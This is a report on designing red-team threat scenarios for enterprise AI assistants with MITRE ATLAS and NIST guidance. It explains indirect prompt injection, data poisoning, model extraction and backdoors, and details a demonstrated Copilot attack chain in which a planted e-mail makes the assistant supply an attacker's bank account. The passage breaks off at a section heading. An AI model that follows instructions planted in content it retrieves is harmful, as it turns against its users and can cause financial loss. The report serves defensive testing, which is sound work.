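# Building red-team scenarios for enterprise AI systems from MITRE ATLAS and the NIST risk frameworks

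## Red-teaming, threat catalogues and enterprise AI systems

Red-teaming is authorised testing in which a team acts as an attacker to find out what a real attacker could achieve. The practice began in the military, moved into computer security, and spread quickly to artificial intelligence (AI) after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Many organisations now run AI assistants that read company documents, search mailboxes and operate other software. An enterprise AI system consists of the AI model and the data, tools, accounts and people an organisation connects to it.

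MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains threat catalogues, which are structured public lists of attack methods. ATT&CK covers computer networks, and ATLAS covers AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes guidance on working out which risks matter to an organisation. A red team can take its attack steps from these catalogues and use NIST's guidance to decide which losses are worth testing for.

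### The parts of an enterprise AI system

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's latest offer and draft a reply. Ordinary software first assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions for the application. It then searches the company's files and mail for relevant passages and adds them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Finally, it adds the employee's request. The model receives all of this as one continuous text and generates more text in response.

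If the surrounding software only displays the model's output, such as a summary, the employee can judge it before acting. In an agent, the software treats some of the output as requests to use tools, for example to query a database or send a message. It runs the tool, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats this until the task is done. Every tool acts under an account. This may be the employee's own account or a service account, which is a login that belongs to a piece of software and may have wider rights than the employee. Logs record what happened if someone has set them up. Some actions may also need a person's approval before the software carries them out.

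In this example the developer wrote the system prompt and the employee wrote the question, but the supplier wrote the offer. Anyone who can send the company an e-mail, edit a shared document or publish a web page that the assistant will open can add text to the model's input. So can anyone who controls an outside service that one of the tools calls. NIST (2025) attributes many weaknesses of these applications to a design in which the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. It compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

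### The basic attacks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions that override the system prompt. The attacker may want to extract confidential text or to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to produce output that its developer or deployer tried to block. NIST cites research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

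An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the assistant. The attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant will read, such as an e-mail, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. The user is often the victim, for instance when the instructions cause the assistant to send the user's files to a stranger.

Data poisoning targets a model's training data. The attacker plants examples that change the model's behaviour either generally or only when a particular trigger phrase appears. Some training sets consist of lists of web addresses, and NIST describes an attack in which someone buys some of the listed domains and replaces their content.

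Model theft can mean copying the model's files from a server, which is a conventional break-in. It can also mean model extraction, in which an attacker sends many crafted queries and infers the model's internals from the answers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, whose work NIST cites, used extraction to recover previously unknown internal dimensions and one layer of commercial models, but what they recovered is far short of a working copy.

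In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with a third-party model, plugin or code library before it reaches the organisation that builds on it. According to NIST, a backdoor in a pretrained model can survive the customer's further training, and conventional vulnerability scanning is not enough to find it.

Indirect prompt injection requires the least of an outsider, since a single e-mail may be enough. Deployers could not count on the model to resist, as NIST judged in March 2025 that current models were still highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. It noted that deployers can design their systems on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it, and that a model able to take harmful actions may take them. On that assumption, security depends heavily on parts of the system that a test of the model alone does not examine, such as the service account's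 rights or the point at which a person has to approve an action.

### Red-teaming and its neighbours

NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The exercise assesses the organisation as well as its systems. NIST defines *penetration testing* as a test in which assessors, usually working under specific constraints, try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. The two can overlap. Under an older NIST wording, penetration testers mimic real attacks and combine several vulnerabilities, much as a red team does. It is more useful to distinguish them by where the testers stop. A penetration tester who gets past an access control has a finding to report, while a red team continues towards the customer records or the payment and watches whether anyone in the organisation notices.

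In *MITRE ATT&CK*, the paper that sets out the design of the ATT&CK catalogue, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe adversary emulation as using intelligence about specific adversaries to copy them and checking whether the organisation can detect or block them at each stage. They reserve "red teaming" for exercises that take an attacker's mindset without such intelligence and try to reach an objective undetected. Other specialists do not separate the two terms. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call the emulation of adversaries the defining feature of red-teaming. The broader usage is more convenient for AI systems because it covers both copying a documented attacker and, where none exists, constructing a plausible one.

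Automated benchmark testing is less like red-teaming. Software runs a standard set of test prompts, called a benchmark, against a model and counts the failures. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the success criterion, which is an observable event the testers agreed beforehand to count as a successful attack. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and good for comparing two versions of the same product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cautions that the score comes from one session and may not be reproducible, and that it can mislead when the prompts do not suit the application, as when testers ask a bank's chatbot questions unrelated to finance.

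Red-teaming can be automated, just as benchmarks can. NIST describes automated red-teaming in which one model writes attacks, a second receives them and a third judges the results, so that the attacking model can refine its next attempt. This is closer to how an attacker behaves than a person pasting in prompts from a fixed list. A fixed list has no objective beyond each single answer, so it can show that an attack prompt worked but not what an intruder could have done next with the company's accounts.

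Red-teaming is also riskier than running a benchmark on an isolated model, because the team may be working on systems that people depend on. The team and the host organisation therefore agree on written rules of engagement, which set out what the team may touch, when it must stop and who can stop it. Sinha and colleagues include legal protection for the testers among the matters to settle in advance.

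### Two meanings of "AI red-teaming"

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a military board game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American military simulations during the Cold War used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to use red teams against classified computer systems, and by then red-teaming meant breaking into something in order to repair it.

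Developers of language models used the term "red-teaming" differently. They worried mainly about what a model might write, such as abuse or instructions for a weapon, and the term came to mean talking to a model until it produced harmful or incorrect output. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, the DEF CON hacker conference hosted what Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise to that point. They object that the practice has since narrowed to flaws in individual models and neglects the systems and organisations around them.

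Sinha and colleagues drew on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional cybersecurity red-teaming, which showed little overlap between the two practices. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported the preparatory agreement with the host, the scanning or the conventional exploitation that make up much of an ordinary engagement. None of the cybersecurity papers reported exploiting an AI component. Commercial teams do not publish much of their work, so the two may overlap more in practice than in the literature.

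Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming. They argue that real attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or through a badly configured server. Components that are each secure can fail in combination, and proper controls can keep a system secure even if some of its components are not. They also report the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own reporting centres and reward schemes for vulnerabilities. On this view, borrowed cybersecurity structures could hold the field back while it is changing fast.

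The opposing view is strongest for harmful output. Judging whether a chatbot has given dangerous medical advice takes expertise that a network specialist lacks, and many model weaknesses have no patch. The view is weaker for an assistant with access to a company's mail. There, attackers would cause familiar losses, such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment, by exploiting accounts and permissions, which cybersecurity teams have tested for decades. From here on, red-teaming means attacking such a system to cause a loss of this kind, and a jailbreak matters only if it helps do that.

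### From tactic to threat scenario

MITRE's catalogues describe attacks at several levels of detail. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, or the attacker's aim at one stage, such as obtaining login credentials. A technique is the "how", a general method of achieving that aim, such as copying stored credentials from a computer. A procedure is a specific way to carry out the technique, using a particular tool on a particular kind of machine. For an AI assistant, the tactic might be gaining initial access, the technique indirect prompt injection, and the procedure writing a specific instruction in white type at the foot of a supplier's invoice.

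MITRE notes that the tactics in ATT&CK have no fixed order and that a single intrusion need not include them all, so somebody has to arrange the catalogue's steps. The arrangement is a threat scenario, which NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines as a set of separate threat events that come from one or more identified sources, follow an order in time and result in harm. NIST's *threat event* definition covers anything that could cause undesirable consequences. The shorter *threat scenario* entry in NIST's online glossary requires only a partial order and omits the harm. The fuller definition is better for testing because a red team needs to know what harm counts as the end of the scenario. For an enterprise AI system, a threat scenario is an ordered set of attack steps by a stated attacker against a stated system, ending in a stated loss.

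According to NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, scenarios are useful because attackers can exploit some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others. Analysing a set of weaknesses together is therefore more useful than rating them one at a time. In the invoice example, the hidden sentence does nothing until an employee asks the assistant about the supplier. The assistant then searches the mailbox for contract prices, which it is allowed to do, and sends them to an outside address. An attack chain is the sequence of techniques in a scenario, each of which makes the next possible. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail outside the company would break this chain at the last step, even though the model would remain just as easy to mislead. NIST adds that scenarios also help explain risks to other people because they present them as a story.

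### What a scenario test has to answer

A catalogue entry is general by design, so turning it into a test requires a specific procedure, system and success criterion. ATT&CK grew out of this problem. MITRE's researchers were staging attacks on a monitored part of their own network to find out how well they detected documented adversary behaviour. The catalogue they built gave the attacking team material for scenarios and the defenders a way to measure progress. Its first public version, in May 2015, held 96 techniques under nine tactics.

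A test's result also covers only the attacks the team tried. Strom and colleagues warn against using ATT&CK as a checklist and call coverage of every technique unrealistic. (For a test programme, coverage is the share of a catalogue's techniques that the team has tried.) One technique may have many procedures, and nobody can list them all in advance, so a defence that stops one hidden sentence may fail against a rewording. Attackers also adapt to defences, which the 2012 guide calls threat shifting. They may change their method, choose another target or wait. NIST's 2025 taxonomy similarly says that evaluations of models may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

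NIST divides likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm. A red team always starts the attack, so its success rate helps estimate only the chance of harm. The success rate is easy to mistake for the probability of an attack, which has to be estimated from other evidence.

Several kinds of evidence help to judge such results. Theory, mostly probability, limits what a given number of failed attacks can establish. Desk comparisons of catalogues show which attacks are missing from each list and whether two analysts give the same incident the same label. In controlled experiments and public attack competitions, researchers can vary one defence at a time and count successful attacks, usually on systems simpler than a company's own. Incident reports cover real attackers, but only those whom somebody caught and chose to write about.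 Surveys record what organisations say they do. Live exercises come closest to real conditions because they involve real staff and accounts, but each one covers a single organisation at one time.

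## How MITRE ATLAS records attacks on AI systems

MITRE publishes ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, as a website and a downloadable data file. The website is easier to browse, but the file makes it possible to count entries and compare their fields. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the guide to the file, lists tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies as its main contents. Many techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques. For example, LLM Prompt Injection has the sub-techniques Direct, Indirect and Triggered. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind most AI assistants. A mitigation is a measure that makes a technique harder to use. A case study describes one attack as a series of steps, each tied to a technique.

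MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021. The catalogue had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, according to the release notes in MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). The notes in MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) add two case studies and leave the other totals unchanged. Version 5.0.0, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists under September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. In the July 2026 file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the entries numbered AML.T0000 to AML.T0090 alone include 77 techniques and 66 sub-techniques, more than the whole catalogue had ten months earlier. The numbering continues to at least AML.T0115.

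These totals are a better measure of MITRE's work on the catalogue than of attackers' activity, because the catalogue can grow without anyone inventing a new attack. In October 2025, for example, MITRE added Process Discovery and OS Credential Dumping, two familiar steps in ordinary network break-ins. In March 2026, it divided Cost Harvesting, which means running up a victim's bill for AI services, into three sub-techniques.

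### Tactics and the link to ATT&CK

The July 2026 file has 16 tactics. They appear here in the rough order in which an attacker might need them.

| Tactic | The attacker's aim |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information about the target's AI systems |
| Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack needs, such as accounts or servers |
| AI Model Access | Reach the model, whether through a public product or with full knowledge of its internals |
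| AI Attack Staging | Tailor the attack to the target, for example by practising on a substitute model |
| Initial Access | Get a first foothold in the system |
| Execution | Run malicious code hidden in AI files or software |
| Persistence | Keep that foothold after restarts and password changes |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by AI-enabled security software |
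| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn what the AI environment contains |
| Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems in that environment |
| Collection | Gather the data the attacker wants |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Get stolen data out |
| Impact | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and data |

Two of the 16 ATLAS tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to ATLAS. The other 14 have counterparts in ATT&CK, and their entries link to them. The 2021 catalogue also had 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK, but the list has changed since. Four of the current tactics were created in 2023 or later, the latest being Lateral Movement in October 2025. According to its description, AI agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

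Some tactic descriptions are narrower than the techniques MITRE links to them. For example, MITRE describes Defense Evasion as avoiding security software that uses AI, such as a malware detector, but in the entry for LLM Jailbreak it says attackers may jailbreak a model as a form of Defense Evasion, to get past the model's own guardrails. A team building a scenario should therefore read the technique entries rather than rely on the tactic's description.

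Links to ATT&CK are rarer among techniques. Of the 143 techniques and sub-techniques numbered up to AML.T0090, 27 have one. These are mostly conventional steps such as Phishing, Valid Accounts (the use of stolen logins) and Exploit Public-Facing Application. A red team can find more detail on these steps in ATT&CK, which is much larger. The October 2026 version of its Enterprise section has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

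MITRE revises the two catalogues separately, so the links between them can become outdated. The April 2026 release of ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into two tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), but the ATLAS file of July 2026 still listed it as one. It is also becoming less clear which attacks belong in which catalogue. The Japanese security news article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) reported that the October release of ATT&CK added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents.

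### Platform labels

Every technique has at least one of four platform labels. Judging by the entries, Predictive AI covers models that classify or score things, such as malware detectors. Generative AI covers models that produce text or images, and Agentic AI covers systems that use tools. Enterprise covers the ordinary computing around these AI systems, including the attacker's own preparations. Phishing and buying a web domain both have the Enterprise label.

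The Enterprise label doesn't cover all the attacks relevant to a company's AI assistant. Filtering the catalogue for it returns stolen logins and phishing but leaves out LLM Prompt Injection, which has only the Generative AI and Agentic AI labels, and AI Agent Tool Invocation, which has only Agentic AI. Testing an enterprise AI system, in the sense used here, requires all three labels, plus Predictive AI if the company also relies on something like an AI-based fraud filter.

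### One technique entry, field by field

AI Agent Tool Invocation is a useful example because most attacks on agents depend on it. Its identifier is AML.T0053, where AML stands for adversarial machine learning. The identifier is more stable than the name. MITRE called the entry LLM Plugin Compromise from its creation in October 2023 until September 2025, so an older test report may use that name for the same technique. The entry also has a longer identifier for software and a field that marks it as a technique.

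The entry describes how an attacker who can influence an agent may cause it to use any tool connected to it, for example to search a private data source, call another application or run code. Some agents have tools that their users cannot reach directly, which gives the attacker abilities those users lack. An agent may also open an installed application through a special kind of link, bypassing the step where a user would normally confirm the action. A tester can use this description to check which tools the agent in the real system has, whose rights they use, and whether any route avoids the confirmation step.

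The entry's platform is Agentic AI, and its maturity label is Demonstrated, which means that somebody has shown the technique working on a realistic system. The entry has no link to ATT&CK. Its modification date is 31 July 2026, but such dates are weak evidence that MITRE has reconsidered an entry, because most of the other entries have the same date, 27 May 2026, which suggests a bulk edit.

The list of references is empty, so readers have to go to the case studies to learn who demonstrated the technique and on what product. MITRE has made this fairly easy since October 2021, when the technique pages on its website began to show examples from the steps of case studies. The entry also has no field for how often attackers use the technique, how likely it is to succeed or how much damage it does.

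### A payment hijacked through an enterprise copilot

One case study concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. In 2024 researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, showed that an outsider could use an e-mail to make Copilot give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier. ATLAS lists a technique for each step in such an attack.

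The attacker first works out which sources the assistant searches (Gather RAG-Indexed Targets). For an assistant like Copilot, these include incoming mail, so an outsider can put text where the assistant will find it. The attacker then uses the product, as any customer can (AI-Enabled Product or Service), to learn how the assistant separates retrieved documents from the user's question (Special Character Sets) and the names it uses for its own functions (System Instruction Keywords).

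With this knowledge the attacker writes the e-mail. Part of it is ordinary-looking text about the supplier's bank account, written so that a search for those details finds it (Retrieval Content Crafting). Another part gives the assistant instructions (LLM Prompt Crafting). Once the e-mail arrives, the assistant's search index contains the attacker's material (RAG Poisoning). The e-mail may also imitate the format of a search result, so that the model mistakes a passage inside it for a separate document (False RAG Entry Injection). MITRE notes that this technique bypasses data monitoring tools, and that nobody can delete the false document directly because it exists only as part of another document.

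The attack resumes when an employee asks the assistant for the supplier's bank details. The search retrieves the e-mail, and the model follows the instructions in it (the Indirect form of LLM Prompt Injection). These instructions interfere with how the assistant uses its search tool (AI Agent Tool Invocation), so its answer uses the attacker's account number instead of the genuine one. The assistant also cites a document the employee has reason to trust (Citations). If the employee pays the supplier's bill, the money goes to the attacker (Financial Harm).

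The attacker never logs in to the company's systems, and the assistant doesn't need the power to make payments, since an employee authorized to pay the supplier does so. A test that checked only for forbidden actions by the assistant could easily miss the attack, because searching the mailbox and quoting from it is the assistant's job. A finance department could stop the fraud without changing the model by phoning suppliers on a known number before accepting new bank details.

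The researchers showed that they could control the assistant's answer, but they did not steal any money. Whether a finance department would have paid depends on checks that the demonstration did not include. A red team that borrows this chain has to decide whether the false answer or an attempted payment counts as success. An attempted payment is much closer to the loss the company cares about.

### How entries reach the catalogue

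Anyone can propose an entry. For case studies, the ATLAS website checks an uploaded file against a schema, a formal description of the fields a case study must have. According to MITRE, the website lists errors if the file does not fit. This check catches missing or malformed fields, but people have to judge from the evidence whether the attack took place as described.

Much of the recent material comes from partnerships. Zenity worked with MITRE on the agent techniques in version 5.0.0, which added 15 techniques and sub-techniques. These include planting false memories in an agent, finding out which tools it has, and sending stolen data out through one of those tools. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a larger project called Secure AI, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began with its member companies in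 2024. By April 2026, the project had helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. It also produced new submission workflows and early playbooks for emulating attacks.

The same project helped ATLAS respond to events faster. MITRE's list of updates shows releases in 18 of the months between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of up to seven months. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases. They also describe the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a quicker format for analysing a new incident while defenders can still use the findings. MITRE's investigation of the agent OpenClaw was part of this shift to faster work.

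Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their contributions. Five are banks, one is a hospital operator (HCA Healthcare), and most of the others are large technology, security or consulting companies. These organisations see many attacks, but small manufacturers and local authorities, which are not represented on the list, may face different ones. Commercial interest may also affect what contributors submit. A company that sells protection for AI agents has good reason to look for attacks on them and publish what it finds. Its demonstrations may still be valid, but this incentive affects which parts of the catalogue grow fastest.

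### What the maturity labels show

MITRE introduced maturity labels for techniques in version 5.0.0. Feasible means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. Realized means a real attacker has used it in an incident. The website can now filter techniques by label, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats.

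The labels show roughly how much of ATLAS is based on real attacks. In the July 2026 file, the 143 techniques and sub-techniques numbered up to AML.T0090 divide as follows.

| Platform labels | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise only | 4 | 14 | 20 | 38 |
| Agentic AI only | 1 | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| Any other combination | 10 | 46 | 34 | 90 |
| All | 15 | 71 | 57 | 143 |

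About 40% of the entries are based on real attacks (Realized), and about half on demonstrations (Demonstrated). More than half of the entries that concern only ordinary computing are Realized, compared with three of the 15 that concern only agents. One of those three, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, is the only Realized entry among the 15 that MITRE added in version 5.0.0. The other 14 additions are Demonstrated. Attackers may not have needed these methods yet, or they may have used them undetected. Agents are also newer than computer networks, so incidents have had less time to occur and reach the catalogue.

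These figures count techniques, not attacks. One case study may involve a dozen techniques, and the same technique may appear in many case studies. The case studies include both real attacks and demonstrations. The Copilot case is a demonstration, while the LLMjacking case involves criminals who take over other people's AI service accounts and resell the access.

A maturity label therefore does not measure how often a technique is used. One confirmed incident is enough for Realized, so a technique that a single attacker tried once in 2021 may have the same label as one that criminals use every week. To estimate frequency, an analyst would need to know how many attacks occurred over a given period and how many organisations were exposed to them, and the label includes neither number. The label also applies to a single technique, not to a chain of techniques. Financial Harm is Realized because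 people have lost money to attackers, but this does not show that anyone has lost money through the chain in the Copilot case.

The filter can mislead a team that uses it to choose its tests. Of the 12 techniques in the Copilot chain, only AI-Enabled Product or Service, LLM Prompt Crafting and Financial Harm are Realized. Setting the filter to Realized would hide every step that connects these three. It would also hide indirect prompt injection, which is only Demonstrated, even though the parent technique, LLM Prompt Injection, and its Direct form are Realized. A team should check the label of the exact sub-technique it plans to use.

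Some labels are also inconsistent. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, in which a criminal imitates a trusted person's voice or face, is labeled Feasible. But according to its description, attackers have carried out extensive campaigns of this kind, and its references include a reported $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup. By MITRE's definition, it should be Realized. Extract LLM System Prompt is also labeled Feasible, while the nearly identical System Prompt entry, under Discover LLM System Information, is labeled Demonstrated. These are only two cases, but they are a good reason to read an entry's description and references before leaving it out of a test.

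### Attacks that never reach the catalogue

An attack can enter ATLAS only if somebody notices it, understands it and makes it public. Each condition excludes some kinds of attack more than others.

Attacks on AI systems can be hard to notice. MITRE notes that some preparation happens offline, and that an attacker who tests an attack on a private copy of the model may send the victim very few queries. Indirect prompt injection may also leave little trace at the victim's end. There may be no malicious program to find, only an e-mail and an assistant using its normal tools under a valid account. If nobody kept the text the model received, investigators may be unable to work out why it acted as it did.

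A victim may also notice the loss without finding its cause. In the Copilot scenario, the company would discover that it had paid the wrong account, which looks like ordinary invoice fraud. An investigator who didn't ask where the employee got the account number might never examine the assistant, and the case would go into the fraud statistics rather than ATLAS. Even if investigators find the cause, the company may prefer not to disclose it, especially if customers or regulators might object.

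Researchers' demonstrations have the opposite bias. Researchers choose their targets, and they have more to gain from breaking a famous product than a system that one company built for itself. Successful attacks are also easier to publish than failed ones. ATLAS can therefore show that an attack is possible, but the number of demonstrations does not indicate how many systems would resist it. For the same reason, a technique's absence from ATLAS is poor evidence that attackers do not use it.

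The Feasible label lets MITRE include a technique in ATLAS before any attacker has used it. This is the best reply to a common criticism of catalogues like ATLAS, that they list attacks people have already carried out, while a capable attacker may try something new. For example, the entry for Resource-Intensive Queries, which covers inputs designed to make a model do as much computation as possible, is based on research and on guidance from OWASP, a software security foundation. Monthly releases also help by shortening the wait between a publication and an entry.

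The reply answers only part of the criticism. Feasible entries make up only 15 of the 143, and each depends on published research. Faster releases help MITRE record attacks sooner but do not help it predict them. However, the criticism matters less for red-teaming than it may seem, because many organisations have not yet tested their systems against the documented techniques, and a team can combine those techniques into a chain that nobody has published.

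Faster releases complicate comparisons over time. A team that had tried 56 of the 112 techniques and sub-techniques in version 5.0.0 would have covered 50% of them. The same work would cover at most 39% of those in the July 2026 file, even if the team's system and defences had not changed. A coverage figure therefore needs the catalogue version beside it.

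## What NIST's risk documents add to a threat scenario

The ATLAS entries for the Copilot attack describe how a false account number reaches an employee. They don't cover how much the company pays its suppliers, who would bear the loss, or whether testing for this fraud should take priority over testing for a leak of salary data. Only the organisation has those facts, and NIST's risk documents help it decide which to collect and how to compare one possible loss with another. One of the documents also contains a red-team requirement that binds some organisations.

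NIST wrote these documents for different purposes between 2012 and 2026, so they overlap, and a scenario needs only a few parts of each. The newest ones use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order told US agencies to do so in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

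### Context, loss and priority in the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations of any size and sector. The framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risk and how to make decisions about it. Under Map, it works out what a particular system is for and what harm the system could do. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with and how. Govern applies at every stage, while an organisation can apply the other three to one system at a time. NIST divides the functions into 72 numbered subcategories, each a short statement of an outcome the organisation should achieve.

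To meet the subcategory MAP 1.1, an organisation documents the system's intended purpose and setting, its users and their expectations, the laws that apply, and the possible effects on people inside and outside the organisation. For the Copilot scenario, the team would learn from this record whether finance staff are supposed to look up bank details through the assistant. If so, they would receive the false answer while following an approved routine. The scenario may still be worth running if they aren't supposed to, because they may do it anyway. The supplier also belongs in the record as an affected party, since it goes unpaid.

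MAP 5.1 covers the size and likelihood of each impact. NIST lists evidence an organisation can use to estimate them, including expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Size is often easier to estimate. Suppose a company pays one supplier €80,000 a week, and the supplier usually waits 30 days before chasing a missing payment. Five payments could go to the attacker before anyone noticed, a loss of €400,000. The finance department can quickly supply the payment amount and the usual delay. Likelihood is harder to estimate because public catalogues such as ATLAS do not record how often attacks happen. Most organisations will have to rely on judgement, and they should write down the basis for it.

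Under MEASURE 2.7, the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience "as identified in the MAP function". That phrase is useful to a red team because it ties the test to the uses and harms already on record. A vendor's general jailbreak score would therefore not be enough for an assistant whose main danger is a misdirected payment. NIST sets no pass mark, and the single sentence that makes up MEASURE 2.7 does not mention red-teaming.

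MANAGE 1.2 calls for organisations to prioritise risk treatment by impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods. This applies to treating risks, not testing them, but a team with time for only two of ten scenarios can use the same criteria to choose. The available methods can change which scenarios come first. For example, requiring staff to phone a supplier before accepting new bank details costs very little, so a company might adopt that rule at once and use the test for a loss that has no cheap remedy.

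Two other parts of the framework address authority. GOVERN 2.1 covers clear roles and responsibilities, which the red team needs to know who can sign the rules of engagement. MAP 1.5 covers risk tolerance, the amount of risk the organisation is prepared to accept. If the tolerance isn't set before the test, managers can call almost any result acceptable.

The framework's generality is also its main weakness for this purpose. An organisation can complete all these subcategories with bad estimates, and nothing in the framework would reveal the mistake.

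### Red-teaming in the Generative AI Profile

In July 2024, NIST published the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which applies the AI RMF to generative systems. It describes 12 risks, including information security, and suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to an AI RMF subcategory.

Several actions under MEASURE 2.7 apply directly to a scenario. MS-2.7-007 is to red-team the AI system against three groups of attacks: abuse of the system to help attack others, such as writing phishing messages; attacks on generative AI, such as prompt injection; and older machine-learning attacks, such as data poisoning and model extraction. MS-2.7-009 is to check regularly that security measures still work. MS-2.7-006 is to measure how much of the advice from security checks and incidents the organisation has carried out. A red team can use this last action to plan a retest, since attackers can still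 exploit unfixed findings.

Under MAP 5.1, the profile also suggests adversarial role-playing and red-teaming to discover unforeseen failures. A team following this action tests before its list of impacts is complete, using the losses already mapped to build scenarios and adding any new losses the tests reveal.

The profile covers a narrower kind of red-teaming than this report does. NIST describes AI red-teaming as an exercise often held in a controlled environment with the model's developers. That suits a laboratory about to release a model. A company that buys an assistant usually has no developers to work with, and much of what it needs to test, such as payment approvals, lies outside the model. The profile also contains little about agents that use tools, which were less common in offices in mid-2024. Its advice on staffing still holds. NIST notes that the quality of the results depends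 on the team's background and expertise, and that an organisation should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them.

### Describing the attacker

A threat scenario needs a specific attacker, and "a hacker" is too vague to test against. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attackers more exactly, by goal, capability and knowledge.

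The goal is the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate. For generative AI there are four:

- **Availability breakdown:** other users cannot get timely and consistent use of the system.
- **Integrity violation:** the system produces output that serves the attacker's purpose instead of its own.
- **Privacy compromise:** the attacker obtains restricted information, from the model itself or from the data it can reach.
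- **Misuse enablement:** the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner placed on the system's use.

Capability means what the attacker can control. An attacker with query access can send the model questions, and one with resource control can change documents or web pages the model will read while it works. The other capabilities are control over some of the training data and over the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

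An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete (white-box) to little or none (black-box), with gray-box covering the cases in between.

In the Copilot case, the attacker's goal is an integrity violation. Their capability is resource control, since they can put an e-mail where the assistant will find it. Their knowledge is gray-box because they can study, as an ordinary customer, how the product handles documents, but do not know how the victim has configured it.

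Recording how much the attacker knows prevents a common confusion about results. A company's own red team may have read the system prompt and know exactly which filter checks incoming mail. Its test is still gray-box, since the team is unlikely to know the model's training data or internals. But the team knows far more than an outsider would at the start, so the test is closer to a white-box one, which Vassilev and colleagues explain is mainly meant to show how a system holds up in the worst case. If the informed team fails, the result is more reassuring than a failure by a team that knew nothing. If it succeeds, an outsider might still need weeks to learn what the team knew at the start. Success rates from the two kinds of team should therefore not go into the same chart.

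The taxonomy describes only part of an attacker. It classifies an attacker's goals by the system property they violate, so it does not cover motives such as money or revenge. It also leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding computers to other taxonomies, although an attacker might well begin by stealing a finance clerk's password. A scenario also has to specify the attacker's goal, because the same technique can serve several. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because a hidden instruction could stop the assistant from searching, make it give a false answer, or cause it to forward someone's mail.

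SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* quotes Vassilev on the changes since the 2024 edition. These included renaming a class of attacks from "abuse" to "misuse" and adding a section on agents. That section was only two paragraphs long and described security research on agents as still in its early stages, though CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, has run its own experiment on hijacking them.

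The next edition devotes much more space to agents. NIST released it as a public draft on 9 November 2026 under a new number, SP 2400-102. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations, and the draft adds a separate index of such attacks. Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, all of whom also worked on the 2025 edition, kept the title and the classification by goal, capability and knowledge. The abstract is almost unchanged, apart from "SI" in place of "AI".

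Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026, so its labels may still change. A team writing a scenario in December 2026 could take its terms from the 2025 edition and use the draft's index to look for agent attacks the team has overlooked. Test records should name the edition, just as coverage figures should name the ATLAS version.

### Rating the risk

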